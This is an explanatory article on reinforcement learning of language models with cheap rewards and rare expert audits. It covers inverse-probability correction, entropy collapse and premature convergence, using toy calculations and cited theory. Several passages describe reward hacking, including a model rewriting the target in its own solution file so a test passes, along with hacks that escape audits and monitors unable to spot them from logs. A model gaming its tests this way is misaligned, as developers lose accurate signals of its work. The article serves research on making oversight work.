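# Entropy collapse and premature convergence when expert audits of a model's outputs are rare

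## Training on a cheap reward with occasional expert audits

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reliable grading is often expensive, so a developer can pay experts to judge a small random share of the outputs and use a cheap automatic score for the rest. The developer weights each expert judgement heavily enough that the training signal is correct on average. Training can still fail through entropy collapse, in which the model's outputs lose their variety early in training, or premature convergence, in which the model settles on an inferior behaviour while a better one is still reachable in principle. Either can happen before the experts have seen enough outputs to change the course of training.

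### Policies, rewards and gradients

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. The model is therefore called a *policy*, written π(y | x) for an output y and a prompt x. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy during training, and its *reward* is the number the grader gives it. Models write word by word, but the grader usually scores only the complete output, so researchers often treat the whole output as a single action, as in *REAL* (2026), a paper on training models to act as judges.

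Training aims to raise the average reward J, which is the sum over all outputs of π(y | x) times r(y). Nobody can list all the outputs a language model might write. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the slope of J into an average over samples:

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

A *policy gradient* method samples an output, finds the parameter change that would make it more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. Williams (1992) named this family of methods REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that, given the current parameters and a single learning rate for all of them, the average update is exactly the learning rate times the true gradient of expected reward.

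Suppose a toy policy has three possible outputs, each with a *logit*, an unnormalised log-score z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing each output's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all three. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy samples the second output and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the second output's logit rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the logits of the first and third fall by those outputs' probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1.

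A reward of 1 means little if every output earns 1, so practical methods use the *advantage*, which is a rollout's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. Subtracting the average does not change the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and it usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Williams's theorem allows such a baseline as long as it does not depend on the output just sampled.

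DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each one. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because GRPO calculates advantages only by comparing outputs within a group, practitioners often use far more samples per prompt than with other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

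*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

H = − Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

With four equally likely outputs and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 1.39. It falls to 0.94 if one output has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, to 0.17 if the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01 each, and to zero if the policy always gives the same answer. The drop from 0.17 to zero matters a good deal in training. At 0.17, the policy still produces each alternative about once in a hundred rollouts, but once entropy reaches zero, even a good grader has no alternatives to reward.

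### Why experts grade only a fraction

Ye and Benton trained two language models directly on expert grades, one to write short stories and the other to plan alignment experiments. They needed on the order of 100,000 graded samples to get strong gains, and used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. At half an hour per judgement, a person would need 50,000 hours to grade that many samples, or roughly 25 working years.

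Much research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising models whose abilities may exceed their supervisors', deals with outputs too difficult for any human to judge. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that quantity is the more central problem, because people could assess any particular output given enough time, but there are far too many outputs to assess them all that way. Ye and Benton (2026) study this setting in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

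*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, drawing heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of its authors. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes, but its performance on all of them counts. For example, the owner of an office cleaned by a robot wants it clean enough to please someone who inspected it for a few hours, but the only practical check every time is whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of the imperfect proxy. Discarding the ungraded episodes and learning only from the rest would generally be very slow. As a first experiment, the paper suggests a simple balancing task with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes.

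*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, studies an agent that pays a fixed fee each time it sees a reward. In the simplest case, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, the fee makes the worst-case loss over n rounds grow as n to the power 2/3, rather than as the square root of n when rewards are free to see. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. The agent in this setting chooses when to see a reward, whereas it would have no control over random audits.

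In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Ye and Benton's recent protocol builds on this approach for language models, alternating between training against a proxy reward and updating the proxy with new expert feedback. In the version that fine-tunes the proxy, the story-writing model recovered about 80% of the gain from full expert grading with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and the experiment-planning model recovered all of it with 10 times fewer. Without updates to the proxy, the models recovered 8% and 39% of the gain, respectively, even with expert checks to decide when to stop training.

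Those protocols use expert judgements to build a better grader. Another approach leaves the cheap grader unchanged and uses them to correct individual rewards. Every rollout gets a *cheap reward*, which is sometimes wrong. With probability p, the *audit rate*, it also gets an *audit*, an expensive and trusted judgement of that rollout. A *hack* is an output that the cheap reward accepts and an audit would reject. In one coding task from *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In the typical hack, the model replaces the target in its own solution file with the value of its expression, so the automatic test passes.

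*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, replace audits with a search for hacks in the training logs. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, starting model and training algorithm, but every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Correctness affects training only through the verifier, so the prompts, outputs, scores and gradients follow the same distribution in both worlds, and no monitor that reads only those records can tell the worlds apart. Doing so requires outside information about correctness, which an audit supplies one rollout at a time.

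### The inverse-probability correction

If audits are rare, simply replacing the cheap reward with the true one whenever an audit takes place would leave the average reward almost as wrong as before. The *inverse-probability correction* scales up each audit to stand for the rollouts that nobody audited. Write C for a rollout's cheap reward, T for its true reward, and Z for a variable that is 1 if an audit happens and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

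R = C + Z (T − C) / p

At an audit rate of 1%, a hack with C = 1 and T = 0 receives a reward of 1 in the 99% of cases that are not audited and 1 − 1/0.01 = −99 in the 1% that are. Its average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, which equals T.

The general proof takes two lines. Z equals 1 with probability p whatever the output, so for any particular output y and any fixed policy π:

E[ R | y ] = C + p (T − C) / p = T

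E[ R ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[ E[ R | y ] ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[ T ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The right-hand side of the second line is the policy gradient that full expert grading would give. The argument requires p to be known and above zero and the audit to be correct, but the cheap reward doesn't have to be accurate. If the experts share a blind spot, T becomes their mistaken verdict, and training pushes the model towards outputs they wrongly approve.

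Li and colleagues credit this correction to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses the same formula to estimate an average from many machine predictions and a few real labels, and also gives its variance, which grows as audits become rarer. Compared with auditing every rollout, the correction adds (T − C)² × (1/p − 1), averaged over rollouts, to the variance of each reward. If a tenth of the rollouts are hacks with an error of 1, an audit rate of 1% adds 9.9, whereas the variance of a true reward that is always 0 or 1 is at most 0.25.

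All of that extra variance comes from *informative audits*, which are audits of outputs whose cheap reward is wrong. An audit that confirms the cheap reward leaves R equal to C. In the example just given, only one rollout in a thousand receives an informative audit on average, and the other 99 hacks in that thousand keep their full cheap reward in the update.

Li and colleagues show that the result holds for GRPO when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, since every step is then linear in the reward. It no longer holds if the advantage is also divided by the group's standard deviation. A large negative reward inflates the standard deviation of its own group, so the division shrinks the penalty the audit was meant to apply. In their worked case, a group of eight contains four hacks and four honest failures, the audit rate is 28%, and the designers want a caught hack to count as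 −0.8, which the correction for the audit rate turns into −5.94. If the audits catch one hack, its normalised advantage is only −2.42, and the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each. Averaged over which hacks the audits catch, the net push on hacks (their summed advantages divided by the group size) is +0.016, very slightly in favour of hacking, whereas auditing every output would make it −0.468. Without the division, the net push is −0.25 under both random and full audits.

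Dropping the standard deviation is easy, but gradient clipping and adaptive optimisers such as Adam are also nonlinear. A gradient that is correct on average may therefore still produce a parameter step that is not.

### One update and many

Even with a plain optimiser that takes steps proportional to the gradient, the proof covers only a single update at a fixed policy. Williams's theorem has the same condition, since its average is over the outputs that the current weights would produce. A training run changes the weights after every batch, and the changed policy generates the next batch. The first update is right on average, but the optimiser computes the second at whichever policy the first produced, so the errors of separate runs need not cancel from then on.

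For the toy softmax policy, the average gradient on an output's logit is the output's probability times its advantage. A good answer that has fallen to one rollout in a thousand therefore gains almost nothing per update, even when the reward is perfect. Moya and colleagues find a related feedback loop in reward hacking. As hacks make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the cheap reward's gradient, which favours further hacking unless other effects of the update outweigh it.

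*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that the average penalty does not alone determine the outcome. It held the nominal expected fine for a bad output constant while varying how often audits happened. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, and a judge model's preference for the trained model's answers rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit probability. Auditing 2% of outputs with a fine of 50 gave a win rate of 0.672, barely above the 0.666 with no audits. The result comes from one pairing of policy and reward model, and the fines are not exactly the correction defined above.

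Damage done early may also be hard to undo. Ye and Benton kept checking their models against the expert during training because they found over-optimisation of the proxy difficult to reverse. At an audit rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred hacks in a row all escape audit, and training rewards each one as a success.

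## Why a correct average update can still end at the wrong policy

A policy with two possible outputs, A and B, is small enough to follow by hand through a whole training run. Each output starts with probability 0.5. The cheap reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The true reward is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the cheap reward is correct for A but 1 too low for B. The audit rate p is 0.01, the learning rate η is 0.1, and training lasts 10,000 steps with one rollout per step.

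This policy has one parameter, the *logit gap* θ, which is B's logit minus A's. B's probability is then b = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies two-output problems with the same parameter. Under the plain softmax gradient, a rollout with reward R changes θ by ηR(1 − b) if the output is B and by −ηRb if it is A.

### Small steps towards A, rare jumps towards B

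At 50/50, a training step has three possible outcomes. With probability 0.5, the policy samples A, which earns 0.5 whether or not an expert checks it, and the gap falls by 0.025. With probability 0.495, the policy samples B without an audit, the reward is 0 and the gap does not change. With probability 0.005, the policy samples B and an expert audits it. The inverse-probability correction then makes the reward 0 + (1 − 0)/0.01 = 100, and the gap rises by 5. The average change in the gap is −0.0125 + 0.025 = +0.0125, towards B.

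The average points the same way at every other policy:

average change in θ = −0.05 b(1 − b) + 0.1 b(1 − b) = +0.05 b(1 − b)

The first term is the drift from the cheap reward, and the second comes entirely from audits of B. Their sum is positive for every b between 0 and 1 and equals the update that full expert grading would give. But until B is first audited, each rollout of A pushes the policy towards A and each rollout of B changes nothing, so every run drifts towards A. Subtracting the average cheap reward as a baseline would make B's rollouts push towards A as well, without changing the average drift.

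A run's success depends almost entirely on whether B is audited at least once. The first audit of B, whenever it occurs in the 10,000 steps, raises B's probability to at least 97.8%. The policy then produces B almost every time, so B is audited about once every hundred steps, and these audits keep its probability high.

### How many audits reach B

An informative audit occurs at each step with probability p × b, so the expected number of informative audits is p times the sum of B's probability over all steps. The calculation below follows the path that the cheap reward alone would produce. A real run leaves that path after its first informative audit and may then receive many more. The chance of receiving none is the same either way, because a run stays on the path until it receives one.

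Write g for the gap in A's favour, so g = −θ. On average g grows by 0.05 b(1 − b) per step. Treating the steps as continuous and integrating from 50/50 gives the number of steps t needed to reach a gap of g, and the sum of B's probabilities along the way:

t = 20 (e^g − e^(−g) + 2g)

Σ b = 20 (1 − e^(−g) + g)

The 20 is 1/(0.1 × 0.5), where 0.1 is the learning rate and 0.5 is the cheap reward's margin in favour of A. After 10,000 steps, g is 6.19 and B's probability is 0.2%. B's probabilities over those steps sum to about 144, so of roughly 100 audits, 1.4 land on B on average. The chance that no audit lands on B is close to exp(−1.44), or 24%.

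These figures use the average drift from ordinary rollouts at each step and leave out sampling noise. The noise is small in this example because an ordinary rollout moves the gap by at most 0.025.

Once g is large, B's probability is roughly 20/t, so its sum over training steps grows only with the logarithm of t. Training ten times as long adds 0.46 expected informative audits. Cutting the share of runs with no informative audits to 5% would take about 24 million steps.

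The 1/t decline is a general feature of the softmax gradient. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that with exact gradients the shortfall from the best available reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that the total shortfall over T steps grows at most as log T. Output A scores highest under the cheap reward, so here the shortfall measures how much probability B still has. *Small steps no more* (2025) gives a matching limit for sampled updates. Even if training drew the same bad output at every step, the combined probability of the alternatives would fall no faster than 1/t. Because the sum of 1/t is infinite, an output whose probability falls no faster than that keeps being drawn. An audit would therefore eventually reach B in every run, but possibly long after any realistic training budget had run out.

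Other update rules reduce B's probability much faster. The *natural gradient* rescales the ordinary gradient to cancel the flattening effect of softmax, so the gap grows by a constant amount, here 0.05 per step. B's probability then falls exponentially, and its sum over an endless run is 20 × ln 2 = 13.9. The expected number of informative audits over such a run is only 0.14, and about 87% of runs never have one.

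| Steps | B's probability, plain gradient | Expected audits on B | Runs with none | B's probability, natural gradient | Expected audits on B | Runs with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.5% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.7% | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 39% | practically 0 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.44 | 24% | practically 0 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 1.90 | 15% | practically 0 | 0.14 | 87% |

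The plain-gradient figures depend on using a single parameter for the logit gap between A and B. If A and B had separate logits, the same learning rate would move the gap twice as fast. Over 10,000 steps, the expected number of informative audits would then be about 0.8, and 45% of runs would have none.

The natural gradient matters in practice because researchers often interpret TRPO and PPO, two widely used training methods, as versions of it (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*). Its sampled form divides each reward by the probability of the output that earned it, which keeps the average update correct. But Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that training can still settle permanently on an inferior output, through a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating.

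Chung and colleagues found that a policy can settle on the worse output even when the reward is always correct. They used the natural gradient on two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0. The baseline was −1, so sampling either output made it more likely. Of 100 runs lasting 200 steps, 5% settled on the worse output at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. The chance of never sampling the better output again is the product, over all later steps, of one minus its probability at that step. This product stays above zero if the better output's probability falls fast enough.

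### The audit rate relative to the learning rate

Both counts contain the same factor, the audit rate p divided by the product of the learning rate and the cheap reward's margin (0.2 in the example). The count is this factor times (1 − e^(−g) + g) for the plain gradient and times ln 2 for the natural gradient. Doubling both the audit rate and the learning rate leaves the factor unchanged, so the counts change little. With the plain gradient, the expected count over 10,000 steps rises from 1.44 to 1.58, and only because the faster learner gets further along its path in the same number of steps.

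With the natural gradient, the outcome depends only on the ratio p/η. The chance of never having an informative audit is 2^(−2p/η), which is 87% at the example's ratio of 0.1, 25% at a ratio of 1, and 0.1% at a ratio of 5.

The inverse ratio, η/p, sets the size of each correction. Here it is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the gap moves by 10 when an audit checks a rare B. A high learning rate with a low audit rate therefore produces few corrections, each very large. Averaging each update over N rollouts of the same prompt helps with both problems, because it multiplies the expected number of informative audits by N and divides the size of each jump by N.

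Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, find a closely related threshold for *bandits*, which are problems like this one, with repeated choices among fixed options and a noisy reward for each. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that the total reward lost over a run grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is somewhat below the difference between the two average rewards. If the learning rate is above that difference, the loss can grow as a power of the run's length. In their simulations, most runs either converged to the better option at the 1/t rate or neglected it to the end.

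They also give a version of the condition that uses the spread of the rewards. It applies to the audit example after we multiply every reward by p, which reduces the audited reward from 100 to 1 and changes the learning rate from η to η/p. With a separate logit for each output, the condition then holds if η is below about 0.38p. At an audit rate of 1%, that limit is 0.0038, and the example's learning rate of 0.1 is about 26 times as large. The condition is sufficient for good behaviour, so a run with a learning rate above the limit may still succeed.

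Noise can do more damage when there are more than two possible outputs. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two good options that are nearly tied, along with many poor ones. As the policy abandons the poor options, the two good ones gain probability. Unless the learning rate is very small, roughly the square of the difference between the two good options' average rewards, noise pushes the probability of one of them close to 1. If that is the worse of the two, the policy has to learn which is better while rarely choosing the better one. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation of training, which Lattimore believes is accurate but does not prove to be.

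Evidence from language models suggests that noise matters even when the average update stays the same. Li and colleagues used a number-combining task to test a correction to the advantages of whole groups that matches full auditing on average for any fixed batch. In all three training runs, it finished 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points below the paper's own auditing scheme on held-out problems, while full auditing finished within about two points of that scheme. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall to the randomness of the estimate and the way it allocates audits, rather than to its average update.

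### One mistaken audit

An audit on B carries a weight of 100 whether or not the expert is right. Suppose the cheap reward correctly scores B at 0, and training has already lowered B's probability to 1%. If an expert then mistakenly approves B, the gap jumps by 9.9 and B's probability rises to 99.5% in a single step.

Correct audits of B would not reverse the mistake, because they would agree with the cheap reward of 0 and so add no correction. The policy would have to recover through the ordinary drift towards A, which would take about 4,200 steps just to get back to 50/50. Errors can therefore decide a run even when they are rare enough to look harmless in an audit log.

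Limiting the size of the correction would make the jump smaller, but it would also distort the average update. If the developer capped audited rewards at 10 in the original example, the audit term would shrink from 0.1 b(1 − b) to 0.01 b(1 − b). The drift of 0.05 b(1 − b) toward A would then outweigh it, and the average update would favor A.

### Underrated rare outputs and overrated common ones

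In the original example, the cheap reward underrates a good output, B, and audits stop finding it. The problem is worse if B is rare from the start. If B starts with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the expected number of informative audits over 10,000 steps is 0.08, and 92% of runs have none.

More audits would only partly solve this. Even if experts graded every rollout, the plain softmax gradient would need about 20,000 steps to raise B's probability from 0.1% to 50%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If the proxy and true rewards disagree only about outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one for a given length of time gives nearly the same policy. The paper calls such errors benign, which here means only that correcting them would have made little difference. The theorem's limit on the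 initial probability of these outputs also shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, describes a trap for methods that learn from batches. A wrong early commitment can make rewarded outputs so rare that a finite batch contains none, and then nothing in the batch corrects the policy. Siboni argues that a better average gradient may speed up learning without changing the final policy, and that this kind of trap is the clearest case in which it changes the final policy too.

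The proxy reward can also make the opposite error and overrate a common bad output, such as a hack. Suppose a hack has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while an honest answer earns 0.5 under both. As before, the proxy reward favours the worse output by 0.5, and the true reward favours the better one by 0.5. But audits now land on the output that is becoming more common. From a 50/50 start, only about 0.01% of runs get through the first 1,000 steps without an informative audit, and an audit at the very start moves the gap by almost 5 towards the honest answer.

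A policy that has already settled on the hack barely responds to even a large penalty. When it samples a hack, the softmax gradient multiplies the reward by the honest answer's probability. At 99.9% hacks, that probability is 0.1%, so the first audit with a reward of −99 moves the logit gap between the two answers by only 0.0099. Nearly every audit is informative at this point, but 10,000 steps include only about 100 of them, and on average they raise the honest answer's probability from 0.1% to just 0.2%.

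Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, use the term sub-optimal saturation for a policy that has become nearly deterministic on the wrong output. They show that both the average gradient and its variance vanish near a deterministic policy, so neither can move the policy away. Their alternative estimator changes only the logit of the sampled output. With an exact baseline, it has the same average as the usual estimator but stays noisy near a deterministic policy, so the policy can escape.

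The size of the gradient is therefore a poor guide to how much is left to learn. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give a case with three outputs worth 5, 4 and 4, where the policy gives the best one a tiny probability of 2ε. The policy's expected reward is more than half a point below the best reward, but the gradient's length is at most 3ε.

An overrated output can stall training even when its proxy reward is below that of the best output. Shang and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with exact gradients and rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. When the mediocre output started out more likely than the best one, the policy concentrated on it and then stagnated. Lowering the mediocre output's reward to −1, an error relative to the true reward, led the policy directly to the best output.

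A similar effect occurred when the language model Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each instruction followed could teach the model only the easier one, whereas rewarding only complete success could teach it both. With some other pairs of instructions, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

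Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so their theory of audits covers only overrated outputs. Their language-model experiment also began well short of saturation, because the model had been trained on examples of which 30% were correct and 30% were hacks. After reinforcement learning without audits, 2.2% of its answers to test prompts were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, with a correction designed to lower the probability of the hacks that the audits found, raised that to 95.2%.

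## What theory says about policies that commit too early

Policy gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each reward. The update then makes the sampled output more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. An update is *committal* if it makes the sampled output more likely, whether or not that output was good. A low baseline makes most updates committal because nearly every reward exceeds it.

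### Baselines with equal variance

Chung and colleagues showed that a baseline does more than reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, which is the usual reason for choosing one. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b\*. Baselines of b\* + ε and b\* − ε therefore give estimates with the same mean and variance.

*Beyond Variance Reduction* compares pairs of baselines set ε above and ε below b\*, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. Both baselines in a pair give the same variance. The experiment used a policy with three outputs, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, trained with the natural gradient. The starting policy gave the best output a probability of 0.6% and the worst one 88%. With ε = 0.5, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best output, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with b\* settled on the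 output worth 0.7.

The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it can drop below 0.7, the second-best output's reward, and each sample of that output then makes it more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that, on this problem, the natural gradient with this baseline settles on an inferior output with positive probability, while a noisier baseline leads to the best output with probability 1. The noisier baseline lies between the two highest rewards, so an update favours the best output whichever output the policy samples. To set it, a developer would already need to know roughly what those two rewards are. The policy's average reward also worked as a baseline in all 15 runs, though more slowly.

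Similar differences appeared in a navigation task on a 10-by-10 grid with four rooms, where the nearer goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest gave 1. Under the natural gradient, policies with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to get stuck on worse routes. At an offset of −1, the agent's final policy reached no goal within the time limit. The differences were smaller under the plain gradient, and in one set of runs the extra entropy from a higher baseline lowered the return.

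Sparse audits make it hard to choose a good baseline. In the earlier example, an unaudited hack earns a reward of 1 and an honest answer earns 0.5. If the baseline is below 1, every unaudited hack produces a committal update. If it is above 1, unaudited hacks lose probability, but so do honest answers. At an audit rate of 1%, the whole correction has to come from the one hack in a hundred that is audited.

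### Whether training can lose an output for good

Suppose a policy keeps sampling the same inferior output, and let q_t be the combined probability of all the other outputs at step t of that streak. The chance that the streak never ends is an infinite product:

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) …

If every q_t is below 1, this product is zero when the q_t sum to infinity and positive when their sum is finite. If q_t = 1/t from the second step on, the product up to step n is 1/n, which tends to zero, so the policy is certain to sample something else eventually. If q_t = 1/t² over the same steps, the product is (n + 1)/(2n), which tends to 1/2, so the policy has an even chance of never sampling anything else.

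Chung and colleagues use this argument to prove that the natural gradient can fail when two outputs are worth 1 and 0 and the baseline is negative. Each sample of the worse output moves the logit gap towards it by at least the step size times the size of the baseline. The better output's probability therefore shrinks exponentially during a streak of such samples, so the sum of these probabilities is finite. For example, if the two outputs start equally likely and the gap grows by 1 per sample, about 30% of runs never sample the better output. A larger step size makes the probability shrink faster, which fits their experiment, where a higher share of runs got stuck at larger step sizes.

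Mei, Dai and colleagues turned the argument into a measure of how aggressive an update rule is, the *committal rate*. It describes what would happen if training sampled one output a at every step:

κ(a) = the largest α for which t^α × (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows

Strictly, the committal rate κ is the supremum of such α. It is 1 if the other outputs' combined probability falls as 1/t, infinite if it falls exponentially, and 0 if it never approaches zero. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that a method can reach the best output with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior output that starts with nonzero probability. If the rate is above 1, the other outputs' probabilities have a finite sum over time, so the method can sample the same inferior output forever.

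The paper applies the measure to three update rules. The third, a normalised gradient, divides the gradient by its length so that steps do not shrink where the objective is flat.

| Update rule | Result with exact gradients | Result with one sampled output per step | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Shortfall shrinks as 1/t | Reaches the best output in probability | 1 |
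| Natural gradient | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any output | Infinite |
| Normalised gradient | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any output | Infinite |

Convergence "in probability" means that the chance of falling short of the best reward by any given amount tends to zero. For the plain gradient, Mei, Dai and colleagues show that the expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t.

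The two rules that learn fastest from exact gradients can fail permanently when the gradients are estimated from samples. The natural gradient's sampled estimate is unbiased, but its variance includes a term r²/π for each output, where r is the output's reward and π is its probability. This term grows without limit as π approaches zero.

A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient. A policy that never changes has a committal rate of 0 and never improves. A natural-gradient policy with a baseline above every reward also has a rate of 0, but each update makes the action it just sampled less likely, and the policy never settles.

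Sampling outputs from a distribution other than the policy can also prevent endless streaks. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then converges in probability to the best output with any bounded baseline, if the update corrects for the different sampling distribution and the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. This is practical with three outputs, but a language model has so many possible outputs that any minimum probability shared by all of them would have to be tiny.

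### Speed against certainty

Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods cannot both reach the best output with probability 1 and have some chance of settling on a single output at a rate faster than 1/t. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The method must commit equally fast to the best output and to at least one inferior output, and sampling the best output every time must raise its probability at least as much as any other sequence of samples would.

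A method can avoid the conflict by committing to good and bad outputs at different speeds. With a baseline between the two highest rewards, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate for the best output and a rate of 0 for all others. It then converges exponentially fast with probability 1, but it has to be given the information needed to set the baseline.

A developer could also run several copies. If a fast method succeeds in a fixed share of runs, the number of runs needed for at least one success grows only logarithmically as the accepted risk of failure shrinks. In the earlier two-output example, about 87% of natural-gradient runs never had an informative audit, so a developer would need 22 runs for a 95% chance of at least one informative audit. Choosing the best run would take more expert grading, because the cheap reward ranks the runs that settled on the worse output highest.

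These theorems assume that sampling an output reveals its exact reward, which Mei, Dai and colleagues call a significant limitation. The assumption makes the failure results more worrying, since the natural gradient can settle on a bad output even if an expert grades every rollout perfectly. The positive results may not hold when audits are sparse, because the reward is then far from noise-free.

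*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022), by members of both research teams, partly closes that gap. It proves that the natural gradient converges to the best output with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t, if the baseline is the policy's true average reward and the reward noise is bounded. The variance of the gradient estimate remains unbounded even with this baseline, but the baseline changes the direction of the updates so that outputs with below-average rewards lose probability when the policy samples them. If the rewards have no noise, no update can then lower the expected reward.

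When rewards are noisy, an update can again do harm, because a bad output can happen to receive a good reward and gain probability, as an unaudited hack does. To keep average progress positive, the proof uses a learning rate that shrinks roughly as 1/t and depends on the true mean reward of the output just sampled. A developer who audits 1% of rollouts knows neither that mean nor the policy's true average reward. The bound on the shortfall also grows with the square of the largest possible reward, so going from rewards of at most 1 to audited rewards of up to 100 makes it 10,000 times as large.

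### Slow progress with exact gradients

Even without sampling noise, plain softmax policy gradient can converge very slowly. Mei, Dai and colleagues quote an earlier bound for a policy with a fixed set of outputs and rewards between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best output has during the run. If c is 10%, the bound is 500/t, and if c is 0.1%, it is 5,000,000/t. If the policy starts with K equally likely outputs, c is at least 1/K, but a pretrained language model does not start out uniform. If the proxy reward lowers the best output's probability early in training, c can be no higher than that lower value, even if the probability later recovers.

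Convergence can be far slower in tasks with many steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct a task with at most three actions in each state. The policy starts out uniform, training starts equally often from every state, and the gradients are exact. Even so, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least as many updates as the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the task's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The theorem requires a long horizon (a discount factor above 0.96), many states and a small learning rate.

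The delay compounds along a chain of states, because the policy can't learn the right action in one state until it has learned what to do in earlier ones. The right action loses probability during the wait, so a longer wait means a longer recovery. If a state takes T updates to learn, the state two places later takes at least on the order of T^1.5. Ignoring constants, a million updates for one state become at least a billion two states later, and about 30 trillion two states after that.

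The construction is a worst case and does not apply when training treats each complete output as a single action. It is more relevant to agents that take many actions before an expert can judge the result. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, note that the natural gradient avoids this problem when gradients are exact, since its bound does not depend on the number of states. The developer of such an agent therefore faces a dilemma, because the natural gradient removes the worst delays when gradients are exact but can commit permanently to a bad output when it learns from samples.

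Shang and colleagues show that severe delays can also occur in a single step with only a few outputs. They assume exact gradients, very small steps, one prompt and a separate logit for each output. Each logit then grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common output with a modest advantage can therefore grow faster than that of a better but rarer output.

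In a simple example, a policy chooses among three outputs worth 1, 0.8 and −1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 92% and 7%. The average reward is 0.676, so the best output has an advantage of 0.324 and the mediocre one 0.124. But the mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.114, about 35 times faster than the best output's 0.003. So the best output's probability falls at first, by about 9% per unit of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps). If the mediocre output were worth −1 instead, the best output's probability would rise from the start, by about 4% per unit.

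The theorem bounds the delay as the best output's starting probability π₀ approaches zero. If the mediocre output keeps its true reward, the time to get close to the best reward is at least of order π₀^(−14/13). In that case, the best output loses probability until the policy is almost entirely concentrated on the mediocre one, where the gradient nearly vanishes. If the mediocre output gets the lowest reward instead, the time is at most of order 1/π₀. The difference between the two times can therefore be arbitrarily large. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, the policy stagnated on the mediocre output for longer when the best output started with a lower probability.

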